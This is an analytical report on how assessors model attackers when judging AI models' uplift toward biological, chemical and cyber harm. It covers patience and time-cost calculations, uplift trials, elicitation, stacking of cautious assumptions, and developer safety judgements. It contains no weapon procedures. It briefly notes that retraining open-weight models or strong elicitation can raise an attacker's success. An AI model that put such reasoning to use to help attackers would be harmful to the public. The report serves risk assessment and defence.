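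Retraining also differs from buying more runs because the attacker pays for it once and it improves every later run. Suppose an attacker could spend $1 million to raise a model's success rate from 1% to 2% per run. For offline work with independent runs, this would be a waste, since a few thousand dollars' worth of extra runs would do the same. Against the live target in the earlier example, where each failure has a 2% chance of ending the attack, the same retraining would raise the highest possible chance of success from 34% to 51%. A large training budget matters most to attackers who can't make many attempts, or who need the model to do something it otherwise never does.

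The study's results shouldn't be applied to newer open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues found that their model often managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and extra attempts did little to fix this. AISI and Irregular describe similar problems in older models but found that models since November 2025 use large budgets much better. DeepSeek v4 Flash, for example, did well on the attack puzzles in July 2026 without retraining.

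## Does saving time matter if the attacker can wait?

Longer runs and a retrained model can help an attacker finish sooner, or help someone succeed who would otherwise have failed no matter how long they tried. In the locomotive example, a model's help might let one beginner learn to machine the parts in a year of weekends instead of two. Another beginner might never get the valve timing right without it.

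Whether time savings can be ignored depends on how long attackers keep trying, because a patient attacker would eventually succeed without them. A model published in 2025 offers a way to calculate this.

### Averaging over patience

The model comes from Clymer and colleagues, who built it around their novice with less than $30,000. It uses a *time-cost curve*, p(t), which is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts time t into it. It also uses a distribution of patience, f(t), which describes how much time different attackers will invest before they stop. The expected harm per year is:

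risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success, with each length of time weighted by the share of attackers who invest that much.

With only three kinds of attacker, the integral becomes a short sum. Suppose 60% of attackers stop after a month and have a 0.08% chance of success, 30% stop after six months and have a 0.39% chance, and 10% stop after two years and have a 0.86% chance. The average chance is about 0.25%, and the most patient 10% of attackers account for about a third of the successes. An assessor who considered only the typical attacker, who stops after a month, would underestimate the average chance by a factor of about three.

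To find how much risk AI adds, an assessor needs two time-cost curves, one with AI and one without. Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for attackers without an AI assistant, but their formula for the risk without AI uses the curve for attackers with one, apparently because of a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would mean that an assistant with no safeguards adds no risk. The calculations below use the no-AI curve instead.

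Clymer and colleagues expect experts to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the distribution of patience and the curve without AI, and to estimate the curve with AI partly from the results of capability tests. They assume that AI changes only how long an attempt takes. Read strictly, this assumption excludes the beginner who would never have solved the valve timing without AI. The formula is more flexible, because an assessor can enter a curve that ends higher as well as one that rises sooner.

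### One month or two years

Suppose an attacker's chance of success after t months is 1% × (1 − e^(−t/12)). The chance rises toward a ceiling of 1%, at a rate set by the time constant of 12 months. It reaches about 8% of that ceiling after one month, 63% after a year and 86% after two years.

Suppose also that attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution, so they are equally likely to give up in any month, however long they have already lasted. If their average patience is m months and the time constant is c months, their average chance of success is the ceiling multiplied by m/(m + c). With an average patience of one month, this chance is one thirteenth of 1%, or 0.077%.

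The table compares an AI model that halves the time constant to six months with one that doubles the ceiling to 2%.

| | Average patience of one month | Average patience of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.077% | 0.67% |
| AI halves the time constant | 0.143% (1.9 times) | 0.80% (1.2 times) |
| AI doubles the ceiling | 0.154% (2 times) | 1.33% (2 times) |

Halving the time constant nearly doubles the impatient attackers' chance of success but raises the patient attackers' chance by only a fifth. The patient attackers still benefit because 24 months is an average, and 22% of them give up within the first six months.

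In percentage points, however, the patient attackers gain about twice as much (0.13 compared with 0.07). The gain would be largest, at about 0.17 points, for attackers whose patience averages eight and a half months. Less patient attackers mostly quit before the extra speed can help them much, and more patient ones would have come close to the ceiling without it. The gain shrinks slowly as patience increases further, so attackers with an average patience of six years would still gain as many points as those who average one month.

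Doubling the ceiling doubles every attacker's chance of success. This adds five times as many percentage points as halving the time constant does for the patient attackers, but about the same number for the impatient ones. An assessor who assumes a patient attacker therefore has more reason to find out which kind of help a model provides.

The example ignores Clymer and colleagues' two-week minimum for an attempt. Leaving out the attackers who quit within those two weeks would raise the impatient group's chances to about 0.11% without AI and 0.21% with the shorter time constant, but the ratio between the two would still be about 1.8.

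### Telling speed from ability

A short trial can't easily distinguish a model that makes attackers faster from one that raises the ceiling on their chance of success. On the curves in the example, an attacker who works for two months has a 0.15% chance of success without AI. The chance is 0.28% if AI halves the time constant and 0.31% if it doubles the ceiling, and no practical trial could separate those two figures. After four years, the chance would be 0.98% without AI, 1.00% with the halved time constant and 1.96% with the doubled ceiling, so the two effects would be much easier to tell apart.

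Few researchers could run a trial for four years. Even after an eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues suggested that future studies might have to give novices more time to finish. Researchers running a shorter trial could instead check whether the group without AI is still improving when the trial ends. If it is, more time might close the gap between the groups, but if it has stopped improving, AI may be providing something that more time would not.

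Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recorded progress in this way in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the novice study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the attacker taxonomy.) Ten people, mostly with arts or social science backgrounds, answered written questions, alternating between using several leading models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did coding and design tasks, each person working either with models or without them.

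Participants had up to 1.5 hours for each question in the four multiple-choice sets and four to six hours for most of the harder tasks. The longest, a virology design task, allowed 13 hours, including two hours of reading.

The study's fourfold gain from access to models (4.16 times, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) seems to be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy, since the paper labels the interval that way. Statistically adjusted accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

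Participants submitted their best answer every half hour. Those with only the internet improved little over time, while those with models improved on most of the task sets. On questions about human pathogens, for example, final scores were 10% without models and 41% with them. A few more hours would probably not have closed that gap, so the models seem to have done more than save time.

This evidence covers only hours of work, while a patient attacker could spend months taking a course, practising, or getting to know someone with the right expertise. Participants could also stop if they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, and most of those who answered the written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Someone with a strong motive might have kept going and eventually improved.

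The virology design task suggests that the models helped partly by saving time. Everyone received the published paper describing the underlying method, and the two groups did about equally well, scoring 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the scores were similar because nobody had to search for the paper. If they're right, some of the models' advantage on other tasks may have come from finding information, which a patient person could do alone. But only about 15 people did this task, and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of their instructions.

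Time also complicates the comparison with experts. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results, but the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30. Extra time can't be the whole explanation, because novices without models had the same limit and scored far below the experts on the virology and human pathogen questions. Still, the experts might have outscored the novices with models if they had been given as much time.

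### How long attackers take

To choose a distribution of attacker patience, an assessor needs evidence of how long real attackers persist. Zhang's 2026 taxonomy draws on two sources, one on terrorist plots and one on network intrusions.

In *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues used mainly federal court records to date the preparations for 272 terrorist incidents in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Zhang gives the interquartile range, the middle half of the plots, as 20 to about 95 days, but that covers only the second quarter. The middle half runs from about 20 to 285 days, with a median of 108. An assessor who copied Zhang's range would treat three months as the upper end of normal, even though about a quarter of the plots took more than nine months.

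Zhang also reports that one in five plots took ten days or less and that 98% took no more than three years. These figures match Smith and colleagues' percentages for individual preparatory acts, such as a purchase or a meeting. They don't describe the length of whole plots.

Planning took longer when the attack was more sophisticated:

| Sophistication of the attack | Up to 20 days | 21–95 days | 96–285 days | 286 days or more |
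|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 49% | 22% | 20% | 9% |
| Moderate | 21% | 42% | 15% | 23% |
| Most | 6% | 22% | 31% | 41% |

The most sophisticated category includes biological weapons, so it is the closest match for a weapons builder. But the match is loose, because the category also includes aircraft and projectile weapons and covers about a third of the incidents that Smith and colleagues could classify.

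For cyberattacks, Zhang uses *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone detects them. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median dwell time in 2025 was 14 days, based on investigations by the security company Mandiant. The median for espionage was 122 days, and some intruders who used one kind of malware stayed for nearly 400. In Zhang's breakdown, 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less and 12% lasted more than six months.

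Neither source measures the patience of someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon. A plot's length shows only how long the plotters took, and someone who attacked after 20 days might have been willing to work for two years. Court records omit people who lost interest before doing anything worth prosecuting, so the data may also leave out the least patient. Researchers counted from the first preparatory act they could date, which excludes earlier private study. Few of these plots can have required as much learning as a biological weapon would.

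Dwell time runs from when the intruder gets into the network to when someone notices them, so it leaves out preparation and depends on how well the defenders search. A ransomware gang that finishes in a week may have no reason to stay longer. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources cover different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies.

Both sources suggest that a single average would hide a lot of variation. Half of the environmental extremist plots took 20 days or less, while 56% of the far-left plots took at least 286 days. The exponential distribution in the worked example also fits the plot data poorly. It would make the mean about 1.4 times the median, but the mean length of these plots was 310 days, nearly three times the median. If patience varies similarly, more people would quit early and more would last for years than the example assumes.

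### Why patient attackers might still benefit from speed

An attacker who is willing to wait may be discovered before finishing, because a longer project gives the authorities more time to find it. Suppose attackers would give up after 24 months on average, but also face a constant risk of discovery that would end their projects after 12 months on average. Whichever happens first stops the attempt, so the average attempt lasts eight months. On the curves in the worked example, halving the time constant then raises the chance of success from 0.40% to 0.57%, a factor of 1.4. The risk of discovery lowers these attackers' overall chance of success, but it increases the benefit of halving the time constant from 0.13 to 0.17 percentage points.

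Evidence is mixed on whether longer plots are more likely to fail. *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief from the American terrorism research consortium START, gives the following results for 262 plots, counting partial successes as successes.

| Length of planning | Number of plots | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 21 days | 60 | 83% |
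| 22–90 days | 47 | 66% |
| 91–120 days | 16 | 38% |
| Over 120 days | 139 | 60% |

The low success rate at 91 to 120 days rests on only 16 plots. Using a later version of the same database, Smith and colleagues found success rates of 76% for plots of up to 20 days and 47% to 49% for every longer duration range. After the first three weeks, extra time seems to have made little difference.

Even the early drop may be due to the difficulty of the attacks rather than to discovery. Simple attacks are quicker to plan and easier to carry out, and 79% of the least sophisticated attacks succeeded, compared with 51% of the most sophisticated. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to compare quick and slow plots of similar difficulty.

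The number of preparatory acts may matter more than the number of days. In the START data, 68% of plots with two or fewer known acts succeeded, compared with 24% of those with more than ten. This could partly reflect how investigators collect evidence, since police who infiltrate a plot probably record more of what the plotters do. But if visible activity gives plotters away, an AI model would reduce their exposure mainly by replacing purchases, meetings or trips, and less by saving months of private reading. Smith and colleagues found that 44% of preparatory acts took place in the last month before the attack and two thirds in the last three months, so shortening early study might remove few of these acts.

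Faster work could also lead to more attempts. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed, but an attacker with two years could make four six-month attempts instead of two 12-month ones. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the overall chance would rise from 2.0% to 3.9%. Halving the time per attempt would help this attacker almost as much as doubling the chance of success per attempt. However, the attacker would need enough money and materials for four attempts.

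A shorter project might also attract people who would otherwise never have started. If AI halved the time constant and also increased the number of patient attackers by 30% (an invented figure), expected successes in that group would be about 1.6 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times from halving the time constant alone. An assessor can allow for this by using a separate number of attempts for the case with AI.

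Attackers may also give up, and a faster project gives them less time to do so. The formula already counts attackers who finish before they would have given up, but the worked example assumes that AI doesn't change their patience. If visible progress encourages people to continue, AI could make them more patient as well as faster. In the example, doubling average patience has the same effect as halving the time constant, because only their ratio matters. If AI did both for the impatient attackers, their chance of success would more than triple, from 0.077% to 0.25%.

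The novice study gives a little indirect evidence about resolve. Participants with models were more confident at every checkpoint, but their written comments expressed more frustration. Both groups were overconfident. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they averaged about 45% accuracy. Misplaced confidence might keep an attacker working longer, or lead them to build on a faulty result and waste months. The tasks lasted only a few hours, so neither confidence nor frustration during them shows who would persist for a year.

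Waiting can also be expensive. If Clymer and colleagues' novice had $30,000, gave up work and lived on $2,500 a month, the money would run out after a year and leave nothing for equipment. A model that cut the project to six months would free $15,000 for materials or a specialist, which could also increase what the attacker is able to achieve.

Some attackers also face deadlines they can't extend. Kutscher reports that exploitation of a software flaw now starts an average of seven days before the fix comes out. Suppose an attacker needs 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, the median in Ablon and Bogart's data, but the target will install a fix in 15 days. Working alone, the attacker finishes too late. With a model that halves the development time, they finish in 11 days and have four days to use the exploit. They could wait for another flaw, but they would face the same problem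 if the software's maker fixed that one as quickly.

A graduate student who will lose access to a university laboratory in six months also has a deadline, even if they are willing to continue for years. On the curve in the worked example, halving the time constant would raise that student's chance of success from 0.39% to 0.63%.

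## Should an assessor assume the best-resourced plausible attacker or a typical one?

Assessors can't test a model against every combination of money, time, equipment and patience, so they have to choose which attackers to represent. This choice can determine whether they judge a model dangerous. They could choose the most capable attacker who might plausibly attempt the harm, or the kind who attempts it most often.

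### The case for the ablest attacker

A claim that a model is safe to release covers everyone who might misuse it. Even if a developer tests the model with many novices and finds no danger, one capable group that succeeds in misusing it would prove the claim wrong.

This argument is strongest for open-weight models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters, ban users or shut the model down if it has underestimated an attacker. As Zhang points out, a developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. It therefore has to consider everyone who might use the model for as long as copies exist, including groups that don't have much money yet. By contrast, a developer that delays a release because of an overcautious assessment can still release the model later.

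Past attacks may also be a poor guide to the worst possible ones. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Yet a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people would add 1,500 expected deaths a year. An assessor who studied only typical attacks would miss nearly all of this added risk.

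### The case for a typical attacker

The FFI study of jihadist cells in Europe found that cheap plots are much more common than expensive ones. Giving a little help to many small groups could cause more harm in total than giving a lot of help to one rich group. A test designed around the rich group may not detect this harm, because the basic explanations that help small groups are useless to people who already have experts.

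Excess caution also has drawbacks. A sufficiently skilled and wealthy attacker could get some use out of almost any capable model, so an assessment that assumed such an attacker would flag nearly all of them and wouldn't help a developer decide which ones need stronger safeguards. Safeguards also hinder ordinary users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that its filters were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Righetti argues for targeted measures, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

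In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the available evidence didn't support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. Newer models have made that conclusion outdated, but the paper's recommendation to analyse the whole chain of steps is still relevant. If an assessor assumes the attacker can already complete most of the chain, the assessment may leave out the steps where most real attempts would fail.

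A "typical" attacker is hard to define. Very few people are on record as having tried to make a biological weapon, and an assessor can't simply assume that they resemble the average terrorist.

### More resources can mean less uplift

A cautious assessor still has to decide whether to focus on the attacker's overall chance of success or on the model's uplift. A richer attacker can make more attempts, which makes success more likely with the model but also without it, leaving less room for uplift.

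Righetti quotes 2024 estimates by Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of the chance that different attackers could succeed with a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The last two columns below give the most that a perfect model could add.

| Attacker | Chance of success without further help | Largest possible gain | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
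| Novice | 0–5% | 95–100 points | 20 times or more |
| Somewhat capable group | 40–50% | 50–60 points | 2 to 2.5 times |
| Highly skilled individual | 55–75% | 25–45 points | 1.3 to 1.8 times |

The group has a lower estimated chance than the skilled individual, although in Righetti's scheme a "somewhat capable group" has $1 million to $100 million and the individual has at most $1 million. If Rose and colleagues used the labels the same way, the best-resourced attacker on this list isn't the most capable.

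These limits apply only to a weapon that the skilled attacker can already make. If the goal is a new kind of weapon, even a well-equipped team of experts may start with almost no chance of success, so AI could improve their chances substantially. An assessor therefore has to specify the goal along with the attacker, because an attacker too capable to be a useful test case for a known weapon could be the most important test case for a new one.

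A model may also speed up skilled attackers even when it adds little to their chance of success. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5, would give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons. It was less certain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

It seems reasonable to combine strong elicitation with modest physical resources in one attacker profile, even though few real novices could have developed the elicitation methods themselves. A novice can download a specialist's software or retrained model, but not the specialist's laboratory. Unlike more money or a better laboratory, better elicitation makes the model more useful without changing what the attacker could do alone, so it can only increase the measured uplift.

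### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

To rule danger out, an assessor has to show that no plausible attacker would gain much from the model. The assessor therefore needs to use strong elicitation and assume the attacker whom the model would help most, who may be a beginner with a good laboratory rather than a rich group of experts. If that attacker gains little, the others should gain less.

To show that a model is dangerous, an assessor should assume only the resources that many real attackers clearly have. If novices with a few hundred dollars and an ordinary subscription succeed at a harmless version of the task, nobody can object that the testers gave them unrealistic advantages. If only a team of specialists with $1 million succeeds, the result shows that such teams are a danger, but not that other attackers are.

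Suppose a developer will act if a model raises an attacker's chance of success by more than one percentage point, and it tests three models under both assumptions, once with the best-resourced plausible attacker and once with a typical one.

| Model | Gain under a modest profile | Gain under the most favourable profile | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 points | 0.4 points | Danger ruled out |
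| B | 0.2 points | 6 points | Unresolved |
| C | 1.5 points | 9 points | Danger ruled in |

An assessor would treat B and C alike using only the favourable profile, and A and B alike using only the modest one. The sensible response to B depends on whether the developer can undo a release. A developer that hosts the model can release it with safeguards, watch how people use it and revise its decision, but one that plans to publish the weights has a much stronger reason to wait for better evidence.

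Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His claim may be too pessimistic about a weak model that fails even the easy parts of a task. It is more convincing for a model close to a threshold, because an attacker the tests did not cover or a better elicitation method could push the result past that threshold.

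### Being cautious about everything at once

An assessor trying to rule danger out might choose a cautious value for every uncertain number. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues is cautious in at least five places:

- The safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for those in the released product.
- The testers who try to get past them are more competent on average than the novices they represent.
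- The developer evaluates account bans conservatively.
- It also leans towards overestimating the current risk.
- Its forecast for the next month allows for the safeguards suddenly failing.

Assuming the best-resourced plausible attacker makes sense when a developer is arguing that risk is below some limit. If this cautious estimate is below the limit, the true risk probably is too. But if the estimate is above the limit, the developer can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the assumptions were too extreme.

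An assessor might set an attacker's money, skill, time, equipment and access to materials each at the 90th percentile, a level that only one attacker in ten reaches. If the five are independent, only one attacker in 100,000 (0.1^5) reaches that level in all of them.

The resulting risk estimate is less extreme than this, because a very high value for one quantity can make up for a moderate value for another. Suppose the risk is the product of five independent quantities, each with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) of the same spread. If the assessor sets every quantity at its 90th percentile, the true risk would exceed the resulting estimate in about one in 480 cases. To get a total at the 90th percentile, the assessor would need to set each quantity at only about the 72nd.

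If each of five factors has a 90th percentile three times its median, multiplying the five 90th percentiles gives an estimate 243 times the median risk (3^5), while the true 90th percentile of the risk is only about 12 times the median.

Real attackers' resources aren't independent, since a rich group is likely to have better equipment and more staff. The stronger the correlation, the less stacking exaggerates:

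| Correlation between the logarithms of any two quantities | Chance that the true risk exceeds the stacked estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 480 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

An assessor can avoid most of this problem by sampling attackers at random, each with a plausible combination of budget, time and equipment, and applying a cautious cut-off only to the final result. The assessor would still have to estimate how these resources correlate, and there is little data on that for the attackers who matter most.

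### What policies ask of testers

Policies on elicitation differ in how capable an attacker they tell testers to imitate. The table compares the Future of Life Institute's summary of the European Union's code of practice with wording that Zhang collected from three developers.

| Policy | What elicitation should match | Attacker this implies |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | At least the state of the art, and the capabilities of potential misuse actors | The ablest, if the two standards differ |
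| OpenAI | The "high end of expected elicitation" by attackers, given their likely access to the model | An able one, among those OpenAI expects |
| Microsoft | The resources "available to actors" | Whichever one the assessor has in mind |
| Meta | "Competent, incentivized adversaries" suited to how the model is deployed | A capable one with realistic limits |

The EU wording is the most generous to the attacker, because "at least" makes the state of the art a minimum. A developer couldn't justify weak elicitation by arguing that the attackers it worries about are unskilled. A test that meets this minimum would be suitable for ruling out danger, but a worrying result wouldn't show that an unskilled attacker could reproduce it.

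OpenAI's wording is also generous but depends on whom the company expects to misuse the model. Microsoft's policy mentions attackers ranging from low-skilled individuals to well-resourced experts, so it could lead to very different tests. Meta says it considers attackers' money and their access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. This comes closest to a full profile, but it gives no amounts.

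Zhang asks whether five attempts or 100 better represent an attacker's time and money, and none of these policies provides an answer. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with five attempts and 87% with 100. Two developers could therefore follow the same policy and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

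When a model is close to a threshold defined by a capable attacker, its developer may be unable to rule out that the model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company also warned, Zhang reports, that a clear rule-out might soon be difficult or impossible. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such judgements was breaking down.

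In June, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 against two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The company treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

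The last two judgements may address different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent, which it considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. A model could make a team of experts much faster without being able to replace any of them. If Anthropic used the same definition in June, Mythos 5 could have helped a well-resourced team a lot and still fallen short of CB-2.

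That definition suits an attacker whose bottleneck is people, such as a group that has money and a laboratory but can't recruit the right scientists. It is less suitable for a state programme that already employs them, because it would gain mainly from faster work or fewer failed experiments. An assessor worried about the state programme would need to measure those gains directly.

Anthropic also changed its description of the attacker during the year. In February it described state programmes, while its April policy gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. Such a team could be private and much smaller than a state programme. Neither description includes a budget, so outsiders can't tell whether the later one sets a stricter or a looser standard.

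Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. This resembles the response to the unresolved model B in the earlier example. Anthropic can respond this way because it controls access to its models, whereas the developer of an open-weight model would have to make a similar judgement without being able to rely on those safeguards after release.

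### Estimating risk across many attackers

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups rather than choosing a single attacker. For each group, he estimates how many people are in it, how likely they are to succeed and how many would try.

His scenario is an epidemic caused by a "lone wolf", which he defines as one to five people who aren't acting under a state or terrorist organisation. He chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI could make more of a difference to them. He therefore regards his estimate as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk, which would also include richer groups and states.

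Righetti asks what would happen if AI helped people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in two ways. In a three-month laboratory trial, it would raise the share who could make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. It would also help them write an operational plan that a panel of national security judges rated satisfactory, with a score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

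GovAI's summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports that such an AI might raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. The full report gives those figures as the median estimates of 11 reviewers. Righetti's own estimates are higher, at 0.15% and about 1.0%. The increase he estimates corresponds to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, before any safeguards.

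He gets these results by multiplying six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who would succeed outside one, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He assumes that a release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. His central estimates for the other four factors are below, with figures before and after the AI where they differ.

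| Group | People with enough money | Could make the virus | Would succeed outside the laboratory | Would try each year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 26% | 0.03, then 0.06 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 26% | 0.01, then 0.02 |

(Righetti's tables label the fourth column as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his totals work only if it is the share who succeed.)

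Multiplying these central estimates gives an annual epidemic probability of about 0.16% without the AI and 1.14% with it, close to his simulated results. The AI reduces the PhDs' share of the risk from about 74% to 21% and raises the STEM graduates' share from 19% to 60%. An assessor who chose the attacker profile that poses the greatest risk today would choose PhDs and miss the STEM graduates, who account for most of the increase.

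### What drives the estimate

The 10-point improvement among STEM graduates accounts for less than a third of the increase. By itself, it would raise the annual probability from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that the AI would double the PhDs' success rate in the laboratory and multiply other people's by ten, which brings the total to 0.69%. The rest, almost half of the increase, comes from his assumption that twice as many STEM graduates and other people would try once they knew that AI improved their chances, and a laboratory trial can't test that.

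The operational help doesn't appear in the numbers. Righetti expects it to raise people's chances outside the laboratory, but he also expects the additional people who get that far to be less able than those who do today. He assumes the two effects roughly cancel out.

Attackers' budgets make little difference to Righetti's risk estimate. He puts the cost of equipment at $10,000 to $100,000 and estimates that about 60% of American PhDs and STEM graduates, and 30% of other Americans, could afford it. If everyone could afford it, and the people this added were otherwise similar to those already counted, the starting risk would be about 1.8 times as high. In his AI scenario, it is about seven times as high. This calculation assumes that anyone with the money could turn it into working equipment, which the history of weapons programmes gives some reason to doubt.

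The uncertainty is much larger than any of these adjustments. Righetti's 90% range for the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. He gets these ranges from 100,000 simulations instead of multiplying all the upper estimates together. Multiplying just two of them, a 1.4% chance of an epidemic and 10 million deaths if one happens, would give 140,000 expected deaths a year, while the upper end of his simulated range is 35,000.

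The reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five people with strong forecasting records. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it seems because they read his reasoning and estimates before giving their own. The experts' median estimate of the annual probability tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

The scenario is also hypothetical. In their mid-2025 trial, Hong and colleagues found no gain close to 10 points on the core sequence of tasks. Repeating the trial with newer models could show whether they now produce a gain that large. It wouldn't show how many people would try, which Righetti considers one of the weakest parts of the evidence.

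## How can resource assumptions be stated, tested and kept current?

Whichever attacker an assessor chooses, readers need enough detail to build the same test. A usable profile lists people, money, time, equipment, materials, model access and number of attempts. Each needs an amount or an explicit "none", because readers will otherwise guess.

### A profile for a harmless project

The beginner who wants to build a miniature locomotive could have the profile below. The last column gives the settings for a trial that compares beginners with and without an AI model.

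| Line | The beginner | Test setting |
|---|---|---|
| People | One person who has never machined metal | Recruit people without machining experience and allow no outside help |
| Money | $700 in total | Participants buy from a simulated catalogue until the money runs out |
| Time | 50 weekends of eight hours | Test the stages separately and record progress at regular intervals |
| Equipment | A garage and hand tools | Supply only those, and fail any plan that needs a lathe the participant hasn't paid to use |
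| Materials | One set of castings at $400, nothing restricted | Supply one set |
| Model access | An ordinary subscription at $20 a month | Use the released product with its normal limits and no retraining |
| Attempts | One at the castings, four at the valve timing | A ruined casting ends the build, and testers stop counting after the fourth try at the timing |

Resource assumptions have to be consistent with each other. A beginner with a $700 budget who spends $640 on the castings and a year's subscription has $60 left, which isn't enough to replace a ruined set of castings. Assuming "three attempts at the castings" would therefore contradict the budget.

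Testers can't reproduce the full 400 hours that the attacker is assumed to have. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had at most 156. Giving participants half-finished engines would let testers study the later stages, but it would also remove the mistakes that a beginner carries over from the earlier ones.

### Fixing the profile before the test

Zhang wants assessors to settle the profile before testing and compares this to a pre-analysis plan, in which medical researchers or economists commit to their methods before they see the data. Without that commitment, a developer whose model scores 65%, above a threshold of 60%, could decide afterwards that the attacker would probably lack a laboratory, and raise the threshold to 70%. The new assumption might be right, but readers couldn't tell whether the developer would have made it after a score of 55%.

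Some changes after a study starts are reasonable. For example, Hong and colleagues accepted a lower DNA yield before they knew which participants had used AI.

RAND's *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* draws on RAND's own tests to discuss the choices made in defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting a test. Resource assumptions can enter at each stage. An assessor might define the attacker as a novice, then design a task that assumes a stocked laboratory, run it with a token budget that a novice would never reach, and score it by the best of ten answers. Each choice may be defensible, but together they don't describe any one attacker.

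Limits that testers adopt for convenience can have the same effect. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a harmless test of how well AI agents analyse biological data, caps each task at under four hours and 48 gigabytes of memory to make results easier to reproduce. According to its limitations section, these caps favour small organisms and tidy data, and leave too little room for large genomes, messy records and long-running analyses. A low score under those caps would be poor evidence of what someone could do with a powerful server and a month of free time. The survey *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research* recommends measuring whether an agent can finish a whole piece of work within explicit limits on steps, time and tools, which at least lets readers compare those limits with the attacker's.

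### What the reporting standard asks for

One of the 28 criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, requires a developer's report to state the type of actor, the route to harm (such as a known or a new pathogen) and the AI capabilities that would make it possible. The report doesn't have to give the actor's money, time or equipment, so the $15,000 in STREAM's example for this criterion goes beyond the requirement.

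The standard is stricter about resources on the model's side. It calls for the developer to report which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how the testers elicited the model's best performance and how many times they ran the test. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges that would indicate danger or safety, and state whether it set them before or after the test. In the example, the developer has registered its 60% threshold with an outside party in advance.

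McCaslin and colleagues limited this first version to question sets and automated tasks, so it doesn't fully cover uplift trials, where assumptions about equipment and materials matter most. Its criteria also apply only to the reporting, so a developer could meet all of them with a badly designed test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23. At least one report partly met 16 of these, and at least one fully met eight. No single test came close to that combined total:

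| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the three gave full details of elicitation, a sample question, or the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. The missing elicitation details matter most here, because without them readers can't tell how skilled with AI the attacker is assumed to be.

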